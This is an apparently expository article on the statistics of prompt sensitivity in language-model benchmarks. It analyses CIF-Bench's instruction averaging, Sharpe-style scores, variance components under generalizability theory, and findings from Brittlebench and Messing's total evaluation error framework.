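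To calculate the score, the researchers adapted templates from FLAN, a collection made for training models to follow instructions, and translated them into Japanese by hand. They used 18 templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 14 for judging whether a sentence is acceptable, 12 for common-sense questions, and 8 each for rating how similar two sentences are and for answering questions about a passage. Some templates ask for a letter and others for a number, so differences in answer format contribute to the standard deviation.

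Raising α can change how models rank. After training on JNLI, a Japanese task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Weblab-10B had a mean accuracy of 0.919 with free decoding, and ELYZA-Llama-2-7B had 0.915. With α = 1, Weblab-10B had a Sharpe score of 0.909 and ELYZA had 0.910, so ELYZA ranked higher.

The researchers also raised α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Rankings changed often on JNLI but hardly at all on the Japanese reading and common-sense tasks. They take this as a sign of larger variance on JNLI. Small penalties were also enough to reorder the models on JNLI because, with free decoding, all 15 had mean accuracies between 0.882 and 0.919.

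At least one of the published Sharpe scores cannot come from this formula with α = 1. With constrained decoding on JNLI, LLM-jp-13B has a mean of 0.553 and a Sharpe score of 0.317, which would require a standard deviation of 0.74, but scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.5. The calculation may have used a different α or contain an error, so the reported changes in ranking are not firm evidence about these models.

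Another problem is that the added 1 makes the penalty depend on the units. With scores between 0 and 1, task A's Sharpe score is 12% higher than task B's. With the same scores as percentages, A gets 60 / 4.16 = 14.4 and B gets 60 / 16.8 = 3.6, so A's score is four times B's. The Sharpe score suits someone who needs a leaderboard with one number per model and wants to penalize models whose scores vary across instructions. Anyone who publishes it should also give the units, α, the mean and the standard deviation, so that readers can apply a different penalty.

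### Scores near 0 and 1

Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so a model's scores have little room to vary when their mean is close to either end. This is a limitation of all these summaries. If the mean is *m*, the variance (dividing by *k*) cannot exceed *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.24 for a mean of 0.60 but only 0.0196 for a mean of 0.98.

Low variance on a very easy task may therefore just mean that the model gets nearly everything right under any wording. On a very hard task, it may mean that the model fails under every instruction. In a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives a score of around 0.25, which is the practical minimum. If task C were such a test, its mean of 0.30 would be close to guessing, and its tiny variance would be little evidence of how well the model handles new wording.

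The limits also affect comparisons between models. A stronger model can have a lower average variance than a weaker one simply because more of its scores are close to 1. Comparing the scores as log-odds, the logarithm of the score divided by 1 minus the score, can reduce this problem. If a better instruction raises the log-odds by 0.5, a score of 0.60 rises to 0.71, but a score of 0.95 rises only to 0.97.

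The choice of scale can matter in real data. Messing analysed MMLU results with average accuracies of 84–85% under four prompts and attributed 2.7% of the variance in the overall result to prompt wording, but 6.1% in a second analysis that used log-odds. Log-odds have no finite value for a score of exactly 0 or 1, so an evaluator with few items may have to adjust those scores slightly or use a statistical model of the individual marks. In either case, readers need the mean score next to the variance to see how much the scores could have varied.

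## What averaging over five instructions did in CIF-Bench

In CIF-Bench, the Chinese Instruction-Following Benchmark, Li and colleagues tested whether several instructions per task give steadier scores than one. They gave each task five equivalent instructions and compared the variance of each model's task-level scores under one instruction and under all five. The variance was lower with five for all 28 models, and they concluded that varied instructions make the evaluation more robust. The scores are more robust, but averaging lowers this variance even if the models remain just as sensitive to wording.

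### The benchmark

CIF-Bench has 150 tasks in Chinese with 100 items each. Li and colleagues adapted 113 of the tasks from existing work, much of it in English, and created the other 37. The tasks include detecting irony, correcting grammar, explaining idioms, translating dialects and playing a role in a text game. The model receives an instruction and the text of an item, with no worked examples.

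Half of the items are public and come with one instruction per task. The other half are private and come with five, including four private paraphrases. Li and colleagues used the paraphrases to test whether a model understands a task or only fits the public wording. A full run on the private half produces 150 × 50 × 5 = 37,500 answers per model.

University-educated native speakers wrote the private items. Specialists then checked them with help from GPT-4, and four researchers inspected a random sample. The whole process cost about $24,000.

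GPT-4 grades classification tasks using accuracy or F1 (which penalizes both missed and wrong labels), and rates creative writing for qualities such as fluency. For the remaining tasks, a small model called BLEURT measures how close the answer's meaning is to the reference. All scores run from 0 to 1. The best model on the private half, Baichuan2-13B-Chat, scored 0.529 overall. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are of historical interest, but averaging has the same effect for any model.

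### The reported fall in variance

The falls in variance ranged from 0.000316 for Belle-13B to 0.008303 for Chinese-Alpaca-13B, with an average of about 0.0039. Li and colleagues report only these differences, not the variance under one instruction or under five, so readers cannot tell whether a fall was a large or small share of the original variance. They also do not give a formula for the variance or say which instruction they used for the comparison.

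Outsiders would find it hard to recalculate the figures because the items are private. A copy of the project's code page on ecosyste.ms, an index of research software, also lists the evaluation code, grading prompts and public data as still to be done.

The variance is most likely taken across the 150 tasks. Li and colleagues use "task-level scores" for a model's average scores on the individual tasks, and the table of falls uses the same term. The figures cannot be variances across phrasings, because a single instruction gives only one score per task. They could be variances across the items within each task, but the paper's terminology makes this less likely.

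On this reading, the figures are changes in the between-task variance:

$$B = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\bar{S}(t)-\bar{S}\right)^2$$

As before, *S̄(t)* is the model's score on task *t*, averaged over the instructions if there are several, and *S̄* is the mean over all *T* tasks.

The published results by category give a rough idea of how large these falls in variance were. Chinese-Alpaca-13B's average scores on the benchmark's 20 categories ranged from 0.181 for translation to 0.724 for role playing, with a variance of about 0.016. If the individual tasks varied at least as much as the categories, the fall of 0.0083 was at most about a third of the starting variance. Belle-13B's category averages ranged from 0.133 to 0.631, so its fall of 0.0003 was probably a tiny share of its starting variance.

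### Why averaging lowers the variance

A model's score on a task under one instruction can be thought of as the sum of three parts:

$$S(t,i) = \mu_t + w_{ti} + e_{ti}$$

The true level *μ_t* is the average score the model would get across all equivalent instructions and repeated runs on these items. The wording effect *w_ti* is how far instruction *i* moves the score from that level, and *e_ti* is noise, such as a model or judge giving a different result on a rerun.

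If the three parts are unrelated, their variances add up. Averaging over *k* instructions leaves the true level unchanged, but positive and negative wording effects partly cancel, and so does the noise. The sum of *k* independent effects has *k* times the variance of one effect. Dividing the sum by *k* to get the average divides its variance by *k*², so the variance of the average is 1/*k* of the original. The expected between-task variance is therefore

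$$\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_w^2+\sigma_e^2 \;\text{ with one instruction} \qquad \sigma_\mu^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_e^2}{k} \;\text{ with } k$$

and the expected fall is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\left(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_e^2\right)$$

With five instructions, the fall is 80% of the combined variance from wording and noise. It doesn't depend on the first term, *σ_μ*², the variance of the tasks' true levels. A model that does well on role playing and badly on translation will still do so after any amount of averaging.

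Other work on evaluation uses the same reasoning for repeated answers to one question. Miller calls the variance of the questions' true scores "immutable", because asking each question again reduces only the randomness in the answers. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, four answers per question halve the variance of the benchmark score compared with one answer, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives a formula with the same structure, where one term stays the same and the other shrinks towards zero as the model answers each question more times. Messing applies the idea to wording by dividing the variance due to prompts by the number of prompts.

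### The three invented tasks again

The three-task example from the variance calculation shows that the fall holds on average. Under the first instruction, the model scored 0.60, 0.80 and 0.30 on tasks A, B and C. The mean is 0.567 and the squared distances from it sum to 0.127. Dividing by 2 gives a between-task variance of 0.063. The other four instructions give variances of 0.024, 0.047, 0.029 and 0.027, and the average of all five is 0.038.

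After averaging over the instructions, the task scores are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.30, and the between-task variance is 0.030, which is 0.008 lower than the average variance for a single instruction. But three of the five instructions give a variance below 0.030, so an evaluator who started with one of those would have found that averaging raised the variance. Under the second instruction, for example, task B's score falls to 0.40, which happens to bring it closer to task C's.

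The average phrasing variance in the example was 0.0087, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.8 × 0.0087, or about 0.007. The actual fall is slightly larger because the scores on tasks A and B tended to move in opposite directions. If an instruction had raised all three scores by the same amount, the between-task variance would not have changed.

The variance of scores averaged over the five instructions can never be higher than the average of the five single-instruction variances. The two are equal only if every change of instruction moves all the task scores by the same amount. If Li and colleagues calculated the variance for each instruction and averaged the results, an increase was mathematically impossible for any of the 28 models. If they used only one instruction per task, a decrease was likely but not certain.

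### What the falls imply about single scores

Dividing a reported fall by 0.8 gives an estimate of the combined variance from wording and noise. Its square root estimates the standard deviation of a model's score on one task under one instruction, around its true level. Li and colleagues did not make this calculation, which is an inference from their figures.

| Model | Fall in variance | Implied standard deviation |
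|---|---|---|
| Belle-13B | 0.000316 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 0.001817 | 0.05 |
| Average fall over the 28 models | 0.003888 | 0.07 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-13B | 0.008303 | 0.10 |

An implied standard deviation of 0.07 means that a typical score on one task under one instruction would be about 7 percentage points from its true level. The estimates rest on several assumptions:

- The reported variance is the between-task variance.
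- The single instruction is typical of the five, neither better nor worse on average and with effects of a similar size.
- The wording effects are unrelated to how hard the tasks are for the model.
- The five instructions have independent effects.

The last assumption is doubtful because paraphrases of one sentence tend to be similar. If they all share a feature that lowers the model's score, averaging over them does not remove that effect. The fall would then understate how much scores might change under a wider range of wordings.

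Luck is a larger problem if the comparison used one instruction per task. By chance, the instructions may raise scores on easy tasks and lower them on hard ones, which spreads the scores out, or do the opposite, which pulls them together. Suppose the tasks' true levels have a standard deviation of 0.20, and wording and noise give a single score a standard deviation of 0.07. With 150 tasks, the expected fall in variance is about 0.0039, but the standard deviation of that fall across draws of instructions would be about 0.002.

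The 28 reported decreases have a standard deviation of 0.0022, so chance could account for most of the differences between models. The table is therefore weak evidence that Chinese-Alpaca-13B is five times as sensitive as Belle-13B. The average of 0.07 is more reliable than any single model's figure, but all the models received the same instructions, so they share some of the same chance error.

If the differences between models were real, a larger fall would mean that the model's scores had varied more with wording or noise to begin with. It could easily be misread as a greater improvement.

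Li and colleagues had five scores for each model on each task, so they could have measured phrasing variance directly. Publishing those 750 scores per model, or just their variance within each task, would have shown which tasks were sensitive to wording without any of these assumptions.

### Overall scores barely moved

Readers can calculate the models' overall scores on the private half with one instruction, which the paper does not list, from two of its tables. One table gives each model's score on the public half, and the other gives the change from the public half to the private half with one instruction. Qwen-72B-Chat scored 0.589 on the public half, and its score fell by 0.068 to about 0.521 on the private half with one instruction. With five instructions, it scored 0.519.

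| Model | One instruction | Five instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 0.521 | 0.519 | −0.002 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 0.518 | 0.529 | +0.011 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 0.502 | 0.512 | +0.010 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.328 | 0.349 | +0.021 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-13B | 0.323 | 0.334 | +0.011 |
| Belle-13B | 0.252 | 0.264 | +0.012 |

ChatGLM-6B had the largest change of all 28 models, and the average change was a rise of just under 0.01. Moving from the public to the private items, with one instruction in both cases, had a much larger effect, lowering scores by about 0.10 on average. Li and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to contamination, meaning that models had seen public items in their training data.

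Overall scores barely move because each averages 150 tasks, each with its own instructions. A wording that lowers a model's score on idioms has no particular connection to the wording used for irony, so the effects largely cancel. If the effects are independent, averaging 150 of them divides the standard deviation by the square root of 150, or about 12.2. A standard deviation of 0.07 per task would therefore shrink to about 0.006 in the overall score with one instruction per task, and to about 0.0026 when averaged over five.

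Averaging over 150 tasks with one instruction each already removes most of the effect of wording on the overall score. The extra instructions matter more for scores on individual tasks or small categories. CIF-Bench has only five coding tasks, for example, so a model's coding score under one instruction per task would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 from wording and noise.

Small changes in score were enough to reverse the order of the top two models. Qwen-72B-Chat led Baichuan2-13B-Chat by 0.003 with one instruction and trailed it by 0.010 with five. The models in third to tenth place kept their order, but several lower-ranked models with very close scores changed places.

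Scores rose for 27 of the 28 models, and this shared direction is harder to explain by chance alone. The increases are not independent evidence, because the models shared the same instructions and an awkward wording could have lowered many scores at once. But the single instructions may also have been slightly worse on average than the paraphrases, which would violate one of the assumptions behind the implied standard deviations. Belle-13B's figures fit those assumptions particularly badly. Its overall score rose by 0.012, but an implied standard deviation of 0.02 per task would normally change it by only about 0.0015.

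This pattern is also the opposite of what Mizrahi and colleagues found for OpenAI's models, which usually scored higher with a benchmark's original instructions than with paraphrases.

### A steadier estimate of the same model

The fall in variance supports using several instructions. A score averaged over five wordings is usually closer to the model's average over all equivalent wordings than a score from one wording is. Messing found a similar benefit on MMLU. With a single prompt, the error in a model's estimated accuracy stopped falling once the evaluator had used every available item. When the budget was large, averaging over prompts as well as items roughly halved the remaining error.

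But averaging does not change how the model behaves. On task B in the invented example, the model averages 0.60 over five instructions, but someone who uses the second instruction gets 0.40. People usually send a model one version of a request, so they do not benefit from the averaging. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) warns that aggregate accuracy can hide this kind of instability, and recommends reporting what a model can do reliably alongside its average over paraphrases.

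Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest reporting several percentiles of the scores over many prompts. The median describes typical performance, and the 5th percentile describes what someone with little skill at writing prompts might get. Five instructions are too few to estimate a 5th percentile, but CIF-Bench could still have published the lowest of the five scores for each task.

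Lower between-task variance does not indicate a more valid test either. Tasks differ in difficulty, and a good benchmark should show this. If a model scored 0.50 on all 150 tasks, the between-task variance would be zero, but the benchmark would not show the model's strengths and weaknesses. Some of the variance also comes from scoring tasks with different metrics. A BLEURT score of 0.5 on a translation task and an accuracy of 0.5 on a classification task do not represent the same level of skill, and averaging over instructions does not correct this.

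In a separate comparison with human judgement, Li and colleagues asked three experts to rate the answers of three models. The correlation between the scores and the experts' ratings was 0.40, and the experts agreed with one another only moderately. Averaging over more instructions could reduce random error in the scores, but it would not correct a grader that consistently rewards the wrong answers or make up for missing content. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech and so produces "precise and incomplete estimates".

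The comparison also cannot show that varying the instructions caused the fall. Five instructions give five answers to every item, and averaging five answers to the same instruction would also reduce noise. At an average score of 0.33, close to that of many models in CIF-Bench, rerun noise on 50 items marked right or wrong could have a variance of up to 0.33 × 0.67 / 50, or 0.0044. The average fall implies that wording and noise together had a variance of 0.0049. Rerun noise is usually well below its upper limit, so wording probably contributed, but these figures cannot show how much. Li and colleagues would have had to compare five different instructions with five runs of the same one to find out.

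## Separating wording from other sources of variance

An evaluator needs different instructions and repeated runs on the same items to tell whether scores vary because of wording or chance. In a crossed design, the model answers every item more than once under every instruction. The evaluator can then average the scores by item, instruction or run and compare the averages to see how much scores vary with each.

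The standard analysis for such data is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioral measurement. It treats the items, instructions and runs in an evaluation as samples from all those the evaluator could equally well have used. It estimates a variance component for each source, which the evaluator can use to predict how precise a larger or smaller evaluation would be. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, applies the theory to AI benchmarks.

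### Two ways an instruction can matter

Suppose a model answers four items under three instructions, and the evaluator knows its chance of getting each item right.

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Instruction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Item 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Item 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Item 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Compared with instruction 1, instruction 2 lowers the score on every item by 0.1. A change that raises or lowers all item scores together is an instruction effect, and it changes the benchmark score no matter how many items there are. Instruction 3 raises the scores on items 2 and 4 and lowers those on items 1 and 3 by the same amount, so the benchmark score stays at 0.6. This item-by-instruction effect has little effect on an average over many items, but it matters to someone who asks only one question.

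A mark on item *d* under instruction *i* in run *r* is then a sum:

$$s(i,d,r) = \mu + a_d + b_i + c_{id} + e_{idr}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a_d* is how easy or hard the item is, *b_i* is the instruction effect, *c_id* is the item-by-instruction effect and *e_idr* is rerun noise. If the effects are unrelated, the variance of a single mark is the sum of their four variances.

One run per combination isn't enough to separate the last two terms. If the model misses an easy item under one instruction, the wording may have made that item harder for it, or the miss may be due to chance. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has this limitation. It crosses patients with models, templates, formats and one further factor, which gives 31 components, but it has only one observation per combination, so the last component also contains the noise.

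Repeated runs also have to generate new answers each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine language models grade the same replies three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the software relaying the requests had returned stored answers, so rerun noise appeared to be zero.

### Estimating the components

Suppose a model has an item variance of 0.10, an instruction variance of 0.0004, and an item-by-instruction variance, including noise, of 0.05. These invented numbers add up to 0.1504, which is the variance of 0-or-1 marks for a model that answers about 82% of items correctly. The standard deviation of the instruction effect is the square root of 0.0004, or 0.02, so a typical instruction moves the score about 2 percentage points from its average.

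An evaluator who doesn't know these numbers can estimate them by running 100 items under ten instructions, once each:

1. From each mark, subtract the item's average and the instruction's average, and add the overall average. Square the results, add them up and divide by 99 × 9. On average this gives 0.05, the item-by-instruction variance with noise.
2. Calculate the variance of the ten instruction scores, which is on average 0.0004 + 0.05/100, or 0.0009. Subtracting 0.05/100 leaves the instruction variance, 0.0004.
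3. Calculate the variance of the 100 item averages, which is on average 0.10 + 0.05/10, or 0.105. Subtracting 0.05/10 leaves the item variance, 0.10.

The 0.0009 in step 2 is the phrasing variance of the ten scores. More than half of it comes from item-by-instruction effects and rerun noise that have not averaged out over 100 items. Someone who cares only about these 100 items should subtract only the rerun noise, because the item-by-instruction effects are a real influence of wording on the score. Someone who wants to know how the instructions would perform on other items of the same kind should subtract both.

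A variance estimate can come out negative by chance, and researchers then usually report it as zero. Most also estimate all the components together by fitting a mixed-effects model, which is the same sum of effects with a variance for each.

The variance due to instruction wording is hard to estimate from a few instructions. Even with no noise, if instruction effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from ten instructions runs from about half the estimate to 3.3 times it. With four instructions, it runs from about a third to 14 times. Adding test items does not narrow these intervals, because the number of instructions stays the same.

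### Why more items are not enough

For a score averaged over *n* items and *k* instructions, each component shrinks by the number of levels it is averaged over:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{S}) = \frac{0.10}{n} + \frac{0.0004}{k} + \frac{0.05}{nk}$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the average over all equivalent items and instructions.

| Items | Instructions | Variance from items | Variance from the instruction effect | Variance from item-by-instruction effects and noise | Standard error |
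|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.000005 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00004 | 0.00005 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.0000005 | 0.007 |

With one instruction, using a hundred times as many items only halves the standard error, to 0.020. Almost all of that comes from the instruction term, which does not depend on *n*, so even a million items would leave the standard error at 0.020.

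The usual formula for error bars leaves out that term. For 10,000 items it gives a standard error of 0.004, about a fifth of the correct figure. Messing demonstrated the problem with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models replied better. Messing replaced the voters with one judge model and one prompt, then calculated 95% confidence intervals in the usual way. With 100 matches the intervals were reasonably accurate, but with 2,000 they contained the right value only 78% of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed them around the result for that one judge and prompt.

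The instruction term matters only to an evaluator who wants to generalize beyond the instruction used.

### What studies have measured for items and reruns

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for benchmark questions. It defines benchmark accuracy as a model's accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy.

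NIST's summary illustrates this with results from 22 models on GPQA Diamond. The usual formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions. A mixed-effects model narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, though it relies on more assumptions about the data. It has separate variance components for differences between questions and for inconsistency on the same question, and an evaluator who varied the wording could add a component for instructions.

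Zhou and colleagues found that variance across programming problems was much larger than rerun noise. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the noisiest model. There were too few problems to statistically distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard. The researchers ran each problem with the same two prompts, but with 99 problems they had little chance of detecting a prompt effect smaller than about 5 points.

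Wang reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that rerun noise is usually larger than item variance, because Wang compared pairs of models question by question. Models of similar ability tend to do poorly on the same questions, so subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes most of the item variance but leaves the rerun noise of both models.

Averaging over reruns helps model comparisons much more when the evaluator pairs the two models' results on each problem. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing. With pairing and averaging, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

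Temperature also affects how much of the variance comes from rerun noise and how much from differences between items. On CRUXEval, another coding benchmark, rerun noise was larger than item variance at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This may also help explain why Zhou and colleagues, who mostly used a temperature of 0.3, found so little rerun noise.

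Wang counts prompt formatting as a source of rerun noise. This is valid if the evaluator draws a new format at random for every question, since the effects then average out over the questions, but not if all the questions share one instruction. Wang points out a similar problem with training seeds, the random numbers that make two training runs of the same model differ. One seed affects the answers to all the questions at once, so noise measured question by question doesn't give the variance of the score.

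### The prompt share in *Brittlebench*

*Brittlebench* tests a wider range of prompt changes than most other studies. Researchers at Meta and two universities applied 15 changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each kind of change, the table shows the largest drop in average accuracy from any single change, in percentage points.

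| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level: typos, missing small words, extra spaces, merged or split words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 to 9.4 |
| Padding: quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 to 21.6 |
| Additions: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 to 14.8 |
| Paraphrase: synonyms, new grammar or free rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 1.2 at most |

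Paraphrases had little effect on most models, but GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost about 5 points under all three kinds of paraphrase, while the two Llama 3.1 models gained 2 to 3 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers suggest it may have made some questions easier by putting them in more standard language.

Other kinds of changes lowered scores more, especially in combination. Applying two at once lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU accuracy by up to about 45%. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped Claude Opus 4.5, reducing its average loss under three word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

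The researchers used a language model to check that the changes kept the meaning of the questions. In 2,400 samples of the four riskiest changes, it flagged only five in which the question had lost something essential, such as the phrase "greater than".

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop in the table, 21.6 points, with accuracy falling from 43.5% to 21.9% when the text had five quotation marks at each end. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same padding reduced accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, far below chance. The scoring program accepted only a letter inside a particular pair of tags, so the model had probably stopped producing answers that the program could read. In HumanEval, models copied split words such as "numbe r" into their code, which then failed its tests. Some of the measured brittleness therefore comes from errors in the form of the output.

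A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between two nearly tied models. The average rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks and 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases. For comparison, one swap between neighbors gives 0.94. Each model answered each version only once, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance.

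To divide up the variance, the researchers calculated the share *q_d* of versions of each item that the model got right:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q_d)}_{\text{item component}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\left[q_d(1-q_d)\right]}_{\text{prompt component}} = \text{variance of all the marks}$$

An item that the model gets right under eight of ten versions contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the average in the prompt component. An item it always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing.

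The prompt component made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and over 25% for the two commercial ones. It made up more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items were the largest source of variance on the other four benchmarks.

The researchers call these shares an upper bound because, with single runs, the prompt component also contains rerun noise. The component also combines the instruction effect with the item-by-instruction effect. Combining them is reasonable for typos, which fall on different words in each item and so lack the common effect that a shared instruction has. But it means the shares do not measure how much a benchmark's average score would change with a new instruction. Only three of the 15 changes are plain paraphrases, and they reword the question rather than the instruction.

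### Messing's total evaluation error

Messing's framework, total evaluation error, treats every choice in an evaluation as a possible source of error: the items, the prompt, the temperature, the model and any judge. It treats items and prompts as samples from a larger population, but the model and temperature as deliberate choices, since an evaluator rarely wants to generalize to all possible models. The prompts must all have the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method.

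Messing tested 200 MMLU questions with every combination of four prompts, three models and three temperatures, running each combination eight times. The shares below are fractions of the variance in the overall average.

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between questions in the same category | 72.2% |
| Models finding different questions hard | 10.5% |
| Differences between categories | 7.7% |
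| Choice of model | 6.7% |
| All prompt terms together | 2.7% |

Average accuracy under the four prompts ranges from 83.9% to 85.3%. The standard deviation of these averages is between 0.6 and 0.8 points, compared with 2 points in the invented example.

The 2.7% applies to an average over four prompts. With a single prompt, all the prompt terms would be four times as large and make up about 10% of the total. That share would grow as the evaluator added questions. Four prompts are also very few for estimating a variance, so the true component could be several times larger.

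Messing originally had a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies were too long and got cut off. Messing excluded the prompt because it broke the rule about answer format. If it had been kept and the cut-off replies counted as wrong, the prompt share would have been 70%. The exclusion is sensible, but it shows how much the result depends on which prompts an evaluator accepts as equivalent.

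On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three judge models marked 141 replies as safe or unsafe. The three components involving the judges made up 73% of the variance of the average, and this share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. Most replies were clearly safe, so the variance came mainly from the 6% that were borderline.

Messing varied the judges' own prompts here. Averaged over the judges, wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, but the prompt-by-judge component was 12.4%, so a new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which crosses models with three prompting strategies, likewise bases its conclusion about prompts on all the variance components, not just the average effect.

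Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, treating each harness (the software that gives the agent its system prompt and tools) as a prompt variant. The leaderboard's own intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Once Messing included the variation between harnesses, the intervals separated none. Harnesses differ in much more than wording, though, so the added variation is not an estimate of phrasing variance.

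### How half and 2.7% can both be right

The two MMLU percentages are not directly comparable because they are shares of different variances. Prompt changes accounted for more than half of the variance of single answers in *Brittlebench*, and for 2.7% of the variance of an average over many answers in Messing's analysis. The percentages in the invented example differ just as much, although the model and its components never change.

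| What the evaluator divides up | Share from the instruction effect alone | Share including item-by-instruction effects and noise |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 0.3% | 34% |
| An average over 200 items and four instructions | 15% | 25% |
| An average over 10,000 items and one instruction | 96% | 98% |

Wording accounts for 34% of the variance in a single answer if the evaluator counts all variation within an item, as *Brittlebench* does. Nearly all of this is item-by-instruction variance and noise, which mostly average out over many items. The instruction effect is only 0.3% of the single-answer variance, but it doesn't average out over items, so it makes up most of the variance in the benchmark score when there are enough items.

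The studies also changed prompts in different ways. Messing's four prompts asked for the same task in the same format. *Brittlebench* included typos and quotation marks, which lowered scores far more than its paraphrases did, and it ran each prompt only once, so its prompt component includes rerun noise. The two figures are therefore not interchangeable, and neither gives the phrasing variance of a typical benchmark. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by publishing the variance components, or their standard deviations in percentage points, because these do not depend on the number of items and instructions in the way that shares of variance do.

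The share of variance due to wording depends on what the evaluator measures, even within one set of answers. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each.

| Source | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
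|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Reruns | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 36.4% does not measure phrasing alone either, because several of the prompts gave the model a different strategy, such as playing a highly creative person. Its published confidence interval, 35.8% to 37.1%, is also much too narrow for a claim about prompts in general, because Haase and colleagues calculated it by resampling the runs while keeping the same ten prompts. Ten other prompts could have given a very different share.

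### Comparing models under one instruction

An instruction that lowers every model's score by 2 points makes the published scores too low but doesn't change the models' ranking. Generalizability theory therefore distinguishes absolute error, which affects the level of a score, from relative error, which affects comparisons. An instruction effect that all the models share contributes only to absolute error, while a model-by-instruction effect, which differs between models, also contributes to relative error.

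The model-by-instruction effect doesn't shrink with more items either. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 2 points for each model and is uncorrelated between models. The gap between two models under one instruction then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, about 2.8 points, however many items the benchmark has. Anand measured the equivalent effect for judges that rate replies on a scale. On MT-Bench, scores from a single judge could not reach the conventional standard of reliability with any number of items.

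All these figures on wording come from models older than today's leading ones. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Brittlebench*, GPT-5.1 in Messing's safety data, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in the study by Haase and colleagues. The variance components may differ for stronger models, partly because scores close to 100% leave less room for variance.

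## Choosing the instructions and how many to use

The average or variance of scores over a set of instructions applies only to wordings like those in the set, so the evaluator has to decide which wordings the result should hold for before writing any instructions.

If a company's software puts every request into the same template, only that template's wording matters for the product. If members of the public will type their own requests, the set of instructions should resemble what they type, including vague and clumsy requests. A leaderboard for general-purpose models has no single group of users, so its makers have to choose one and say which.

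### Where the wordings come from

Researchers often write the instructions themselves. For *DOVE*, a large public collection of model answers, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) wrote and checked 13 instruction templates for each dataset, drawing on the templates of MMLU and HELM and on paraphrases from earlier studies. Expert instructions are usually clear and easy to check, but they tend to resemble published templates. Models may have seen those templates in training, so they may score higher with expert instructions than with ones written by ordinary users.

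Collecting instructions from users avoids this problem. For *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, Ceballos-Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) collected prompts from medical doctors for a range of clinical tasks. Doctors are a useful group to test because few have much practice writing prompts, and a wrong answer can do more harm in medicine than in most fields.

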